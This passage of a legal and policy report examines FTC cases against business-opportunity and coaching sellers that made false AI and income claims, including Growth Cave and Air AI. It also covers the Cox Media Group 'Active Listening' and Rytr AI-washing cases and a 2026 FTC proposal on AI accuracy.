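| Settlement order | Filed 26 February 2024 | Filed 23 June 2025, entered 11 August | Approved 30 July 2025 |
| Judgment | $21,765,902.65 | $25,000,000 | $15,768,702.41 |
| Property surrendered | The companies' assets, plus bank, investment and cryptocurrency accounts | The companies' assets, many personal and business accounts, and the proceeds of two houses | Frozen funds at six financial firms and the proceeds of a property in Pompano Beach, Florida |
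| Banned from selling | Online marketplace stores and coaching about them | Any business opportunity or business coaching | Any business opportunity |

Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025) gives the date the court entered the Ascend order, and Digital Policy Alert's *New Jersey District Court issued ruling in lawsuit against FBA Machine* gives the New Jersey date.

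Only for Automators did the FTC give even a rough value. It said the surrendered assets were worth "millions of dollars" in total.

The FTC must have meant at least $2 million by that, which is about 9% of the judgment. At that minimum, a buyer who lost $30,000 would get roughly $2,750 before costs, compared with $83 for an Air AI buyer who lost the same amount.

A house may account for much of the value. Peregrine Worldwide, a company owned by Chapman, allegedly received nearly $7.5 million of buyers' money, about a third of the alleged losses of Automators' buyers, and used it to buy a home. The FTC named Peregrine as a "relief defendant", meaning someone who holds money from a scheme without being accused of running it, and the settlement required the company to give up its property too. The FTC later named Rozenfeld's wife as a relief defendant as well.

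The Ascend Ecom and FBA Machine orders give no total value for the property, which may be worth less than the list suggests. Basta could sell his house in Seminole, Florida, or let the lender foreclose on it, which might leave nothing for buyers of the online stores. Sale costs, existing debts on the property and the receiver's fees come out of the proceeds from the Pompano Beach property before the FTC gets any. In its complaint against Ascend, the FTC also said the defendants appeared to have already dissipated more than $25 million, about all they were accused of taking.

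The courts suspended the rest of each judgment, though in Ascend's case only for Basta and Leung, not their companies. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the orders require courts to treat the alleged facts as true if the FTC later has to enforce a judgment. This makes it very hard for a defendant who lied about his finances to escape the debt through bankruptcy.

### The wording of the Ascend ban

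The FTC's *[Proposed] Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) permanently bans the Ascend defendants from taking part in "advertising, marketing, distributing, promoting, or offering for sale" any business opportunity or business coaching program. It also bans them from helping others do so, including by writing advertisements, answering customers' complaints, finding potential buyers or processing payments.

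The order defines a business opportunity almost exactly as the Business Opportunity Rule does. That definition alone would let the defendants sell a course on running an Amazon store, as long as they did not promise locations, outlets, customers or a buy-back.

The coaching ban closes that gap by covering any product whose seller claims to "coach, train, or teach" a buyer how to set up, run or improve a business. Selling a $20,000 course on starting a marketing agency would violate the Ascend order even if all of its advertising were true. The FTC's summary of the Air AI ban does not mention coaching.

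The other two bans are narrower than Ascend's. Rozenfeld may sell coaching. The Crestos may sell both coaching and business opportunities, such as vending-machine routes, provided they avoid online marketplace stores. Chapman is under no ban. But the Automators order requires all the defendants to give coaching buyers, a week before they pay, much the same written disclosures that the Business Opportunity Rule requires for business opportunities.

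All three orders also forbid the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase profits. The FTC included this term in the Automators and FBA Machine settlements even though it had not brought a separate charge about AI against either. The defendants can still sell AI tools if their claims about the tools are true.

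## Growth Cave: coaching and software sold with promises of income

Of the companies in these cases, Growth Cave, a California company, sold the products most like Air AI's. It sold coaching along with GrowthBox, software that it said used AI to do nearly all the work of setting up and selling an online course. The FTC alleges that Growth Cave's offers cost thousands of people about $50 million. The defendants settled in 2025 and 2026 and, unlike Air AI's owners, had houses, sports cars and investments to surrender.

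### Six things to buy

Lucas Lee-Tyson founded Growth Cave and ran it with Osmany Batte, who called himself Ozzie Blessed. Jordan Marksberry was operations manager. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes these offers from Growth Cave and two newer companies the men ran:

| Offer | Price | Promise | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|---|
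| Knowledge Business Accelerator | $3,500 to $9,800 | An online course earning $20,000 to $50,000 a month | Most buyers never made a sale |
| Digital Freedom Mastermind | $30,000 to $50,000 more | Growth Cave would do nearly all the work on the course | Buyers got templates and had to film their own advertisements |
| Cashflow Consulting Academy | $4,800 to $6,800 | Paid work texting and calling customers for wealthy business owners | Many graduates got no work |
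| Buffalo Bridge | $6,800 | Credit repair and up to $50,000 in interest-free funding | Instructions to apply for several credit cards |
| PassiveApps | $1,999, or about $10,000 more for a finished app | An "AI system" that would help launch a phone app in 14 days | Not stated |
| Apex Mind | $4,850 | Much the same as the Cashflow academy | Not stated |

The sales process was nearly the same as Air AI's, including a long video that people had to watch before a sales call. Growth Cave gave the price of the Accelerator only on that call and usually sent the contract after the buyer had paid.

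Lee-Tyson, Batte and Marksberry claimed that the strategies they taught earned Growth Cave $60 million a year. This is hard to believe, because the FTC estimates that buyers lost less than that in total over about four years.

Growth Cave marketed some of its offers to existing customers. It advertised the Mastermind to Accelerator buyers who were struggling, and said there were only 25 places. About 100 Mastermind buyers attended an event for them in Austin in April 2023. At the lowest price, they would have paid a total of $3 million. Someone who bought the Accelerator, the Mastermind and Buffalo Bridge at the top prices would have spent $66,600.

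### A guarantee that cost nothing to keep

Growth Cave told Accelerator buyers that it guaranteed them $10,000 in profit. On one recorded call, a salesperson mentioned the guarantee more than 30 times and called it a "safety net". He said the profit would come on top of the $9,800 price, so the buyer would end up with $19,800.

Buyers who later asked for refunds learned that the contract promised only that Growth Cave would keep working with them until they made $10,000. The company could keep that promise even if a buyer never earned anything. Air AI's guarantees, by contrast, entitled buyers to a refund, at least on paper.

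Lee-Tyson also said that every person who had launched a course had made at least $10,000 in the first 30 days. The FTC alleges that this was false, because several buyers ran their courses for 30 days or more without making any profit. Even if the claim had been true, most buyers could still have earned nothing, because Growth Cave let them launch only after their advertisements reached certain results in tests.

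According to the FTC, Growth Cave did not track its buyers' finances. If so, it could not have had proper evidence of what they typically earned, even if individual success stories were true. The complaint against Air AI contains no similar allegation about that company's records.

### What GrowthBox did

In the compulsory video, Growth Cave said its AI software would "automate nearly 100 percent of the process". The FTC alleges that users had to upload their advertisements, set appointments and enter messages to customers by hand. Much ordinary marketing software works this way and can be useful, but it leaves most of the work to the user.

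The FTC objects that the GrowthBox software did not do what Growth Cave had promised, which is also its main objection to Air AI's phone agent. The FTC does not say whether GrowthBox contained any AI.

The coaches were supposed to help with everything else, but they often took days to answer a question. Some buyers went through five or more coaches, each of whom had to learn about the course from the beginning. When advertisements failed to attract customers, Growth Cave's experts frequently told buyers to claim that people would make a lot of money from their courses. Without evidence, this would have been the same kind of claim that had persuaded the buyers to join.

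The FTC alleges that most Accelerator buyers never made a sale but gives no percentage, so its evidence on buyers' results is weaker than in the FBA Machine case.

### Selling jobs with customers who had no sales

The Cashflow academy allegedly placed some of its graduates with people who had bought the Accelerator. Suppose Ruth pays $6,800 to learn how to sell by text message, and Growth Cave places her with Sam, who has paid $9,800 to create a skincare course. Sam has no customers and no list of people for Ruth to text, so she makes no sales and, because she works only on commission, earns nothing.

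In the video for the academy, Lee-Tyson and Batte gave a very different example, in which a graduate would text 50 people a day, persuade three of them to buy, and earn $375. At $125 a sale, Ruth would need 55 sales to recover her fee.

The video also featured four successful "clients" who were Growth Cave employees. As far as the FTC could tell, they were the only academy graduates the company had ever hired. Apex Mind later used the same testimonials. PassiveApps reused testimonials from Accelerator buyers, so they appeared to recommend an app business when they were describing online courses.

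Growth Cave offered to help buyers fund these businesses under the name Buffalo Bridge, which it presented as a partner company. The interest-free "institutional funding" consisted of credit cards with introductory rates of 0%. Growth Cave had promised to improve buyers' credit records, but applying for several of these cards added inquiries to those records.

### Why the FTC could treat the coaching as a business opportunity

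Growth Cave said its advertising experts would put each course in front of "the hottest ready-to-buy prospects". The FTC treated this as a promise of customers, so it could apply the Business Opportunity Rule to the coaching program itself. It did not do this with Air AI's Access Card.

The credit-repair charges gave the FTC another quick way to get refunds. The Credit Repair Organizations Act bars companies from charging for credit repair before they finish the work, and the FTC can enforce the Act as if it were one of the agency's own rules. The $6,800 upfront fee would have been illegal even if Buffalo Bridge had repaired everyone's credit.

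None of the complaint's fifteen counts is specifically about AI. The GrowthBox claim fits best under the count alleging that Growth Cave misrepresented the help it offered.

### From the freeze to the settlements

The FTC sued on 10 February 2025 in the Central District of California. Three days later, the court froze the defendants' assets before hearing from them. All three men then agreed to preliminary injunctions.

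The *Stipulated Preliminary Injunction as to Defendants Osmany Batte and Apex Mind, LLC* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) contains the judge's finding that the FTC was likely to win. The finding carries less weight than it would after a contested hearing, because Batte had agreed to it. The injunction also let him spend up to $30,000 a month on living expenses and lawyers for six months, and two months at that limit would exceed the total that the Air AI defendants had to pay in their settlement.

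In May the FTC added two companies to the case. One was LLT Research, through which Lee-Tyson sold PassiveApps. The other was Friendly Solar, which had allegedly received more than $7 million from Growth Cave without providing any services. The FTC alleged that it was a shell company for one defendant's earnings.

Marksberry settled first, and the court filed his order on 25 August 2025, the day the FTC sued Air AI. Judge David O. Carter signed Lee-Tyson's order on 23 January 2026, and the court filed Batte's the same day. The FTC's web page still listed the Growth Cave case as "Pending" in May, so the same label on the Air AI page is weak evidence that the Air AI case remains open.

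### What each defendant had to surrender

Each of the three men's orders contains a judgment of $48,597,538, but this is one shared debt that the FTC can collect only once. The US District Court for the Central District of California issued all three orders under the title *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief*: one against Marksberry (2025), one against Lee-Tyson and his companies (2026), and one against Batte, Apex Mind and Friendly Solar (2026).

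| Defendant | Surrendered | Allowed to keep from these assets |
|---|---|---|
| Marksberry | $35,000, a bank account and two brokerage accounts | Nothing |
| Lee-Tyson, Growth Cave and LLT Research | Five business accounts, four investment accounts, a house in Woodland Hills and a Mercedes van | $100,000 of the investments and $722,151 to $822,151 from the house |
| Batte and Apex Mind | A Rolls-Royce, a Ferrari, two investment properties and $40,000 from the sale of a Cadillac | The rest of the Cadillac money |
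| Friendly Solar | Two bank accounts | Nothing |

The court suspended the rest of the judgment on the usual condition that the defendants had told the truth about their finances. Lee-Tyson and Batte also had to complete their sales and transfers. If any of that property remained unsold after six months, the court could appoint a receiver to sell it.

Lee-Tyson keeps an extra $50,000 if the house sells for at least $5.2 million, or an extra $100,000 at $5.5 million. Suppose it sells for $5.3 million and the mortgage, taxes and fees take $3.5 million. Of the remaining $1.8 million, Lee-Tyson would keep $772,151 and the FTC would get $1,027,849. The bonus gives him a reason to hold out for a good price, since any extra money would otherwise go to the FTC.

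He could keep over $800,000 despite buyers' large losses, perhaps because state law often protects part of a home's value from creditors. That amount is more than 16 times what Air AI's defendants had to pay in total.

The court entered a separate judgment of $7,565,000 against Friendly Solar, but its accounts held only about $43,000, the amount the FTC said the company had to transfer. Some of the missing money may have paid for property that Batte surrendered, though the orders do not show where it went.

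The FTC said Lee-Tyson and Batte would have to sell "millions of dollars' worth of assets". If those sales raised $2 million for buyers, a person who lost $30,000 would get about $1,235, compared with $83 for an Air AI buyer with the same loss. The real figure could be lower, because the FTC may have counted the property's value before subtracting mortgages.

### The bans

The orders permanently ban Lee-Tyson, Batte and Marksberry from selling business opportunities or credit repair, helping others sell them, or owning any part of a company that sells them. Unlike the Ascend order, these orders do not ban coaching, so Lee-Tyson could still sell a course on making online courses if he did not promise to provide customers or outlets.

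He would have to advertise it much more carefully. The seller must have written evidence that any earnings it claims are typical for people like the buyer, and must show that evidence on request. Anyone who gives a testimonial must clearly disclose a job or other material connection with the seller.

The defendants have to report certain changes in their work and businesses for ten years, half as long as Air AI's reporting period. The FTC may also pose as a customer to check on them.

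### What the clause on AI adds

The orders against all three men forbid them from falsely claiming that "a product or service will use artificial intelligence (AI) to maximize revenues" or that AI will "otherwise enhance the profitability, effectiveness, or efficiency" of a product.

The orders also contain a general ban on misrepresenting "any other fact material to consumers", including how a product performs. Growth Cave's claim about GrowthBox would violate that ban too, because a seller whose software does little of the promised work has misrepresented its performance, whether or not he mentions AI. The AI clause therefore adds very little to the general ban.

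The AI clause could still make the orders easier to enforce. Under the general ban, a defendant might argue that buyers did not care whether AI did the work. The AI clause does not require the FTC to show that buyers cared. It also gives the defendants a specific warning, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they had misunderstood the order.

In *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets the clause as covering false claims that a product uses AI and false claims that AI will make it work better or earn more. Claims about performance or earnings fit the wording easily, but a false claim to use AI is a less certain fit if the seller only puts "AI" in the product's name and claims no benefit from it. Most buyers would take the name to imply some benefit, though, and the general ban would probably apply anyway.

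The clause on AI claims became broader during the case. Batte's preliminary injunction covered only false claims that AI would "maximize revenues", but the company had mainly promised that GrowthBox would save work. The later wording added "efficiency", which covers such promises. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* with FBA Machine has a similar clause without that word, and it applies only to the defendants' own goods and services. The Growth Cave clause covers any product, so Lee-Tyson would violate it if another company paid him to make false claims about its AI app.

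In February 2026, DLA Piper expected the FTC to keep using this language in orders over similar marketing. The FTC's list of bans in the Air AI settlement, published seven weeks later, does not mention AI.

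## Whether Air AI was a case about AI: the comparison with Cox Media Group and Rytr

The legal charges against Air AI fit the usual case of false income promises better than a case about AI washing, which means exaggerating what a product's artificial intelligence does or falsely claiming that it has any. Several commentators have nonetheless treated the lawsuit as an AI-washing case. Two other FTC cases, against Cox Media Group and the writing tool Rytr, involved no business opportunity, so they show more clearly how the agency treats AI itself.

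### Two readings of the lawsuit

DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), published the day after the FTC sued, highlighted two of Air AI's claims: that its phone agent could work on its own, and that buyers could use it to replace staff or avoid hiring them. The firm thought this might be the first consumer protection case over either kind of claim. Three weeks earlier, it had predicted that the FTC might pursue such claims.

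DLA Piper counted Air AI as the FTC's twelfth AI-washing case since 2024 and its fourth of 2025. Seven of the twelve involved business opportunities or coaching, so most were also about promises of income. FTC staff noticed this overlap early. When the agency announced five AI cases as "Operation AI Comply" in September 2024, staff called three of them "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

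The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit leaned towards the second reading. It described the Air AI case as part of a wider FTC effort against misleading claims about earnings and refunds, and mentioned it alongside a $145 million settlement over the marketing of health insurance.

Lawyers disagree about how many AI-washing cases the FTC has brought. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, says the agency started more than a dozen in 2025 and that scrutiny has, if anything, intensified. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox case of May 2026 as the thirteenth since 2024. That works out to eight cases in 2024, four in 2025 and one in the first five months of 2026. Fleischaker's figure looks more like the total for the whole period. If DLA Piper is right, the FTC filed no new cases of this kind for almost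 nine months after suing Air AI, though it was still settling old ones.

### What the complaint supports

Air AI's advertising fits the definition of AI washing. The FTC alleges that much of it focused on the phone agent. Besides the claims about memory and training, one slide promised that the agent would get cheaper every year and would never cost the buyer payroll taxes or benefits. Fleischaker writes that the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, often faults AI marketing for selling features that do not exist yet. Air AI allegedly did this with Sherlock, the analytics tool.

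None of the complaint's four counts mentions AI. Only the telemarketing count expressly mentions performance, alongside refunds and earnings, and it leaves out the licence. In the factual part of the complaint, the FTC devotes 19 numbered paragraphs to earnings claims and refunds, and about eight to what the phone agent was supposed to do and how it failed.

To test the two readings, suppose Air AI had sold licences to resell an answering service staffed by people, with the same stories of $450,000 in thirty days and the same buy-back clause. The FTC could have kept all four counts almost word for word.

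If the phone agent had failed exactly as alleged, but Air AI had promised nobody any income and had paid every refund, there would be no Counts I and II. Count III would cover only the claims about performance, and Count IV only the missing disclosure document. The FTC would still have a case, but a much smaller one, with no charge on behalf of licence buyers about the software they paid up to $100,000 to resell.

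The faulty agent still matters to the larger case because it helps explain why buyers earned so little. The AI claims also made the income promises easier to believe. If software could do a full-time employee's job for a fraction of the cost, businesses would want it, and someone who got in early might well make a lot of money.

So Air AI was mainly a case about promises of income, with AI as the reason to believe them. This fits the FTC's own description. When it sued, Christopher Mufarrige, the director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, criticised companies that market AI tools with "false promises of unrealistic investment returns and guaranteed refunds", neither of which is a claim about what AI can do.

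DLA Piper is right that the claims about autonomous agents were new, but the case did little to settle how far a seller may go in making them. The complaint cites no test results for the agent, such as the share of calls it completed, and the defendants settled before a court had to decide what "the entire job of a full time agent" must include.

### What Cox Media Group sold

Cox Media Group is a Georgia radio and television broadcaster that also sells marketing services to small businesses. In 2023 it began offering them a service called Active Listening. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Cox, the company said that phones, televisions and smart speakers overheard people's conversations, and that AI picked out those who were about to buy something. Cox agreed on its website that this was creepy, and wrote, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI".

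Suppose a roofer in Orlando signed up. According to Cox, if a couple five miles away mentioned their leaking roof over dinner, a microphone would pick it up and the couple would appear on the roofer's weekly list of likely customers. Cox offered territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles and urged businesses to claim theirs before a competitor did.

The FTC alleges that the service used no voice data. Cox was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup. The lists came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people, and the brokers presumed that the people on a list shared some interest or characteristic. Those people lived all over the country, so most of them would have been no use to a roofer in Orlando.

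Some customers doubted that the service was possible, and others asked whether it was legal. Cox allegedly coached its staff to tell them that the data came from 570 sources, including Amazon's Alexa, Google and Samsung. Staff also said people had agreed to be recorded when they accepted the terms of their apps and devices. The FTC said this did not count as consent, and that Active Listening would also have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

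Cox blamed a vendor. In a statement quoted by The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), it said that its local marketing team had relied on the vendor's materials and that it had withdrawn them quickly. The FTC's *Complaint* against the vendor, MindSift, partly supports this account. It alleges that MindSift gave Cox the line "Where do you want us to listen?" and ghost-wrote answers to sceptical customers. But Cox itself made the claims to its customers, and if it had asked to see some of the voice data, it would presumably have learned that there was none.

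The FTC (2026) announced final orders on 27 August against Cox, MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The FTC intends to use the $930,000 for refunds to Cox's customers. The firms may not misrepresent their marketing services, their use of voice data, people's consent to it, or how precisely they can target an area. The Desk reports that Cox admitted no wrongdoing and that its order generally lasts 20 years. Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

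Cox's customers already had businesses and wanted advertising, and the FTC does not accuse Cox of promising them any particular income. The false claim about the technology was the main thing Cox did wrong. Yet the single count against Cox covers voice data, consent and location and, like the four counts against Air AI, does not mention AI.

This weakens one argument for the second reading of Air AI. The FTC has no special rule on AI claims, so it charges a lie about AI as it would a lie about any other product. The absence of an AI count is therefore weak evidence of what a case concerns. A more useful test is how much of the case would remain without the technology claims. Very little of the Cox case would remain, but most of the Air AI case would.

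### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

Rytr sells an online writing service that uses generative AI. One of its features wrote customer reviews. A user could enter a few words about a blender, for example, and get back a convincing review with details the user never supplied.

The FTC brought its case against Rytr in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. It alleged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, a legal theory under which a company can be liable for supplying the tools for someone else's deception. It also called Rytr's review-generating feature an unfair practice because it could produce any number of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and the order of 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

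Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then the two dissenting commissioners, voted against the order. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled it. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for means and instrumentalities, and finds that Rytr fits none of them:

1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr had written any itself.
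2. The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's feature also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published a false review.

The charge of unfairness failed for a similar reason. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC found that its earlier complaint had not shown any likely injury. In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson had argued that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers or billboards.

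The comparison with pencils is a little too favorable to Rytr. The company's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, and few people could honestly review a thousand purchases. That was a good reason to investigate what those users did with the reviews, but a weaker reason to ban the whole feature without knowing what they had done.

The FTC reconsidered the Rytr order after the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. Where appropriate, the agency was to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision to set aside the order as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

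The plan probably affected the timing more than the reasoning, since Ferguson had made his main arguments ten months before it appeared. The FTC's argument about innovation also depends on its conclusion that Rytr had broken no law. It reasoned that the order therefore protected nobody, which made any burden on AI undue. A company that had deceived its customers could not use that argument. The FTC sued Air AI only a month after the White House published the plan, and DLA Piper took this as a sign that the agency did not see the plan as a barrier to such cases.

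### Which AI claims the FTC pursues now

Under Ferguson, the FTC goes after companies that lie about what their AI does, and is much less willing to punish a company because customers might misuse its product. It made this distinction in the Rytr decision, where it promised to keep holding companies accountable if they deceive consumers about what their AI can do. After the Air AI settlement, Julia Solomon Ensor of Reed Smith told CFO Dive that the Rytr decision was "not a free pass for false or deceptive claims".

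The FTC charged MindSift with supplying the means and instrumentalities of deception, a theory it had rejected for Rytr five months earlier. DLA Piper believes this was the first such charge since the Rytr decision. It thinks the charge fits the theory's traditional use because MindSift allegedly wrote the false sales language that Cox used.

That could matter to a company with resellers, such as Air AI. If a licence holder had shown a dentist Air AI's slide about an agent that needed no training, the FTC might have held Air AI responsible for deceiving both the dentist and the licence holder. The FTC did not bring such a charge, perhaps because so many licence holders allegedly never found a customer.

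The FTC is also willing to protect businesses. Seven of the last eight cases on DLA Piper's list, including Cox, concerned claims made to businesses. Many of Air AI's buyers were small business owners too, and they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a phone agent works.

Mufarrige defends these cases as good for AI. When the FTC sued Air AI, he said false promises "undermine legitimate business's adoption of AI". A month later, in remarks quoted by DLA Piper, he argued that businesses and consumers will not adopt AI widely unless they trust the market. *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, made the same argument.

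This is plausible. A garage owner who paid $25,000 in 2023 for an agent that hung up on callers may refuse to try a much better one in 2026, and may warn other garage owners off. Honest sellers then lose customers because of a product they never sold. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but the case against Air AI does not depend on it, because taking people's money with false promises would be wrong even if it made AI more popular.

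Mufarrige does not want new rules, however. Early in 2026 he said the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in rulemaking, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Without a rule on AI claims, the FTC has no quick way to get refunds for buyers when a seller lies only about its software and only online. DLA Piper points out that the agency would have had to use the slower process against Cox if the company had refused to settle.

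### The 2026 proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement on AI, but on a different subject, which it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its users if it distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons without telling them. It also suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require such changes, and gives Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example. President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025, with a deadline of 11 March, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*.

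Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposal as a significant extension of the law that would apply the ban on deception to how companies design their models, as well as to what they say about them. If a company adjusted its hiring software to comply with a state law against discrimination and did not tell its customers, the FTC might call that deceptive under the proposal, even if the company had never advertised the software as neutral.

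Critics want the FTC to drop the proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports action against genuine deception. But in a joint comment with other groups, EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC decide which AI answers are accurate enough. The groups also said that it exceeded the FTC's powers and was so vague that officials could use it to put improper pressure on AI companies. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act.

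The critics have a good case, partly because of the FTC's own reasoning about Rytr, where the agency refused to act without evidence that anyone had published a false review. Its new proposal relies heavily on what users generally expect from AI. That is much harder to establish than what a company told them, which the FTC could show in Air AI's case by producing the slides and contracts.

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. A final statement would do little for buyers like Air AI's, because lying about a phone agent is already illegal and the statement would not give the FTC a quicker way to win refunds.
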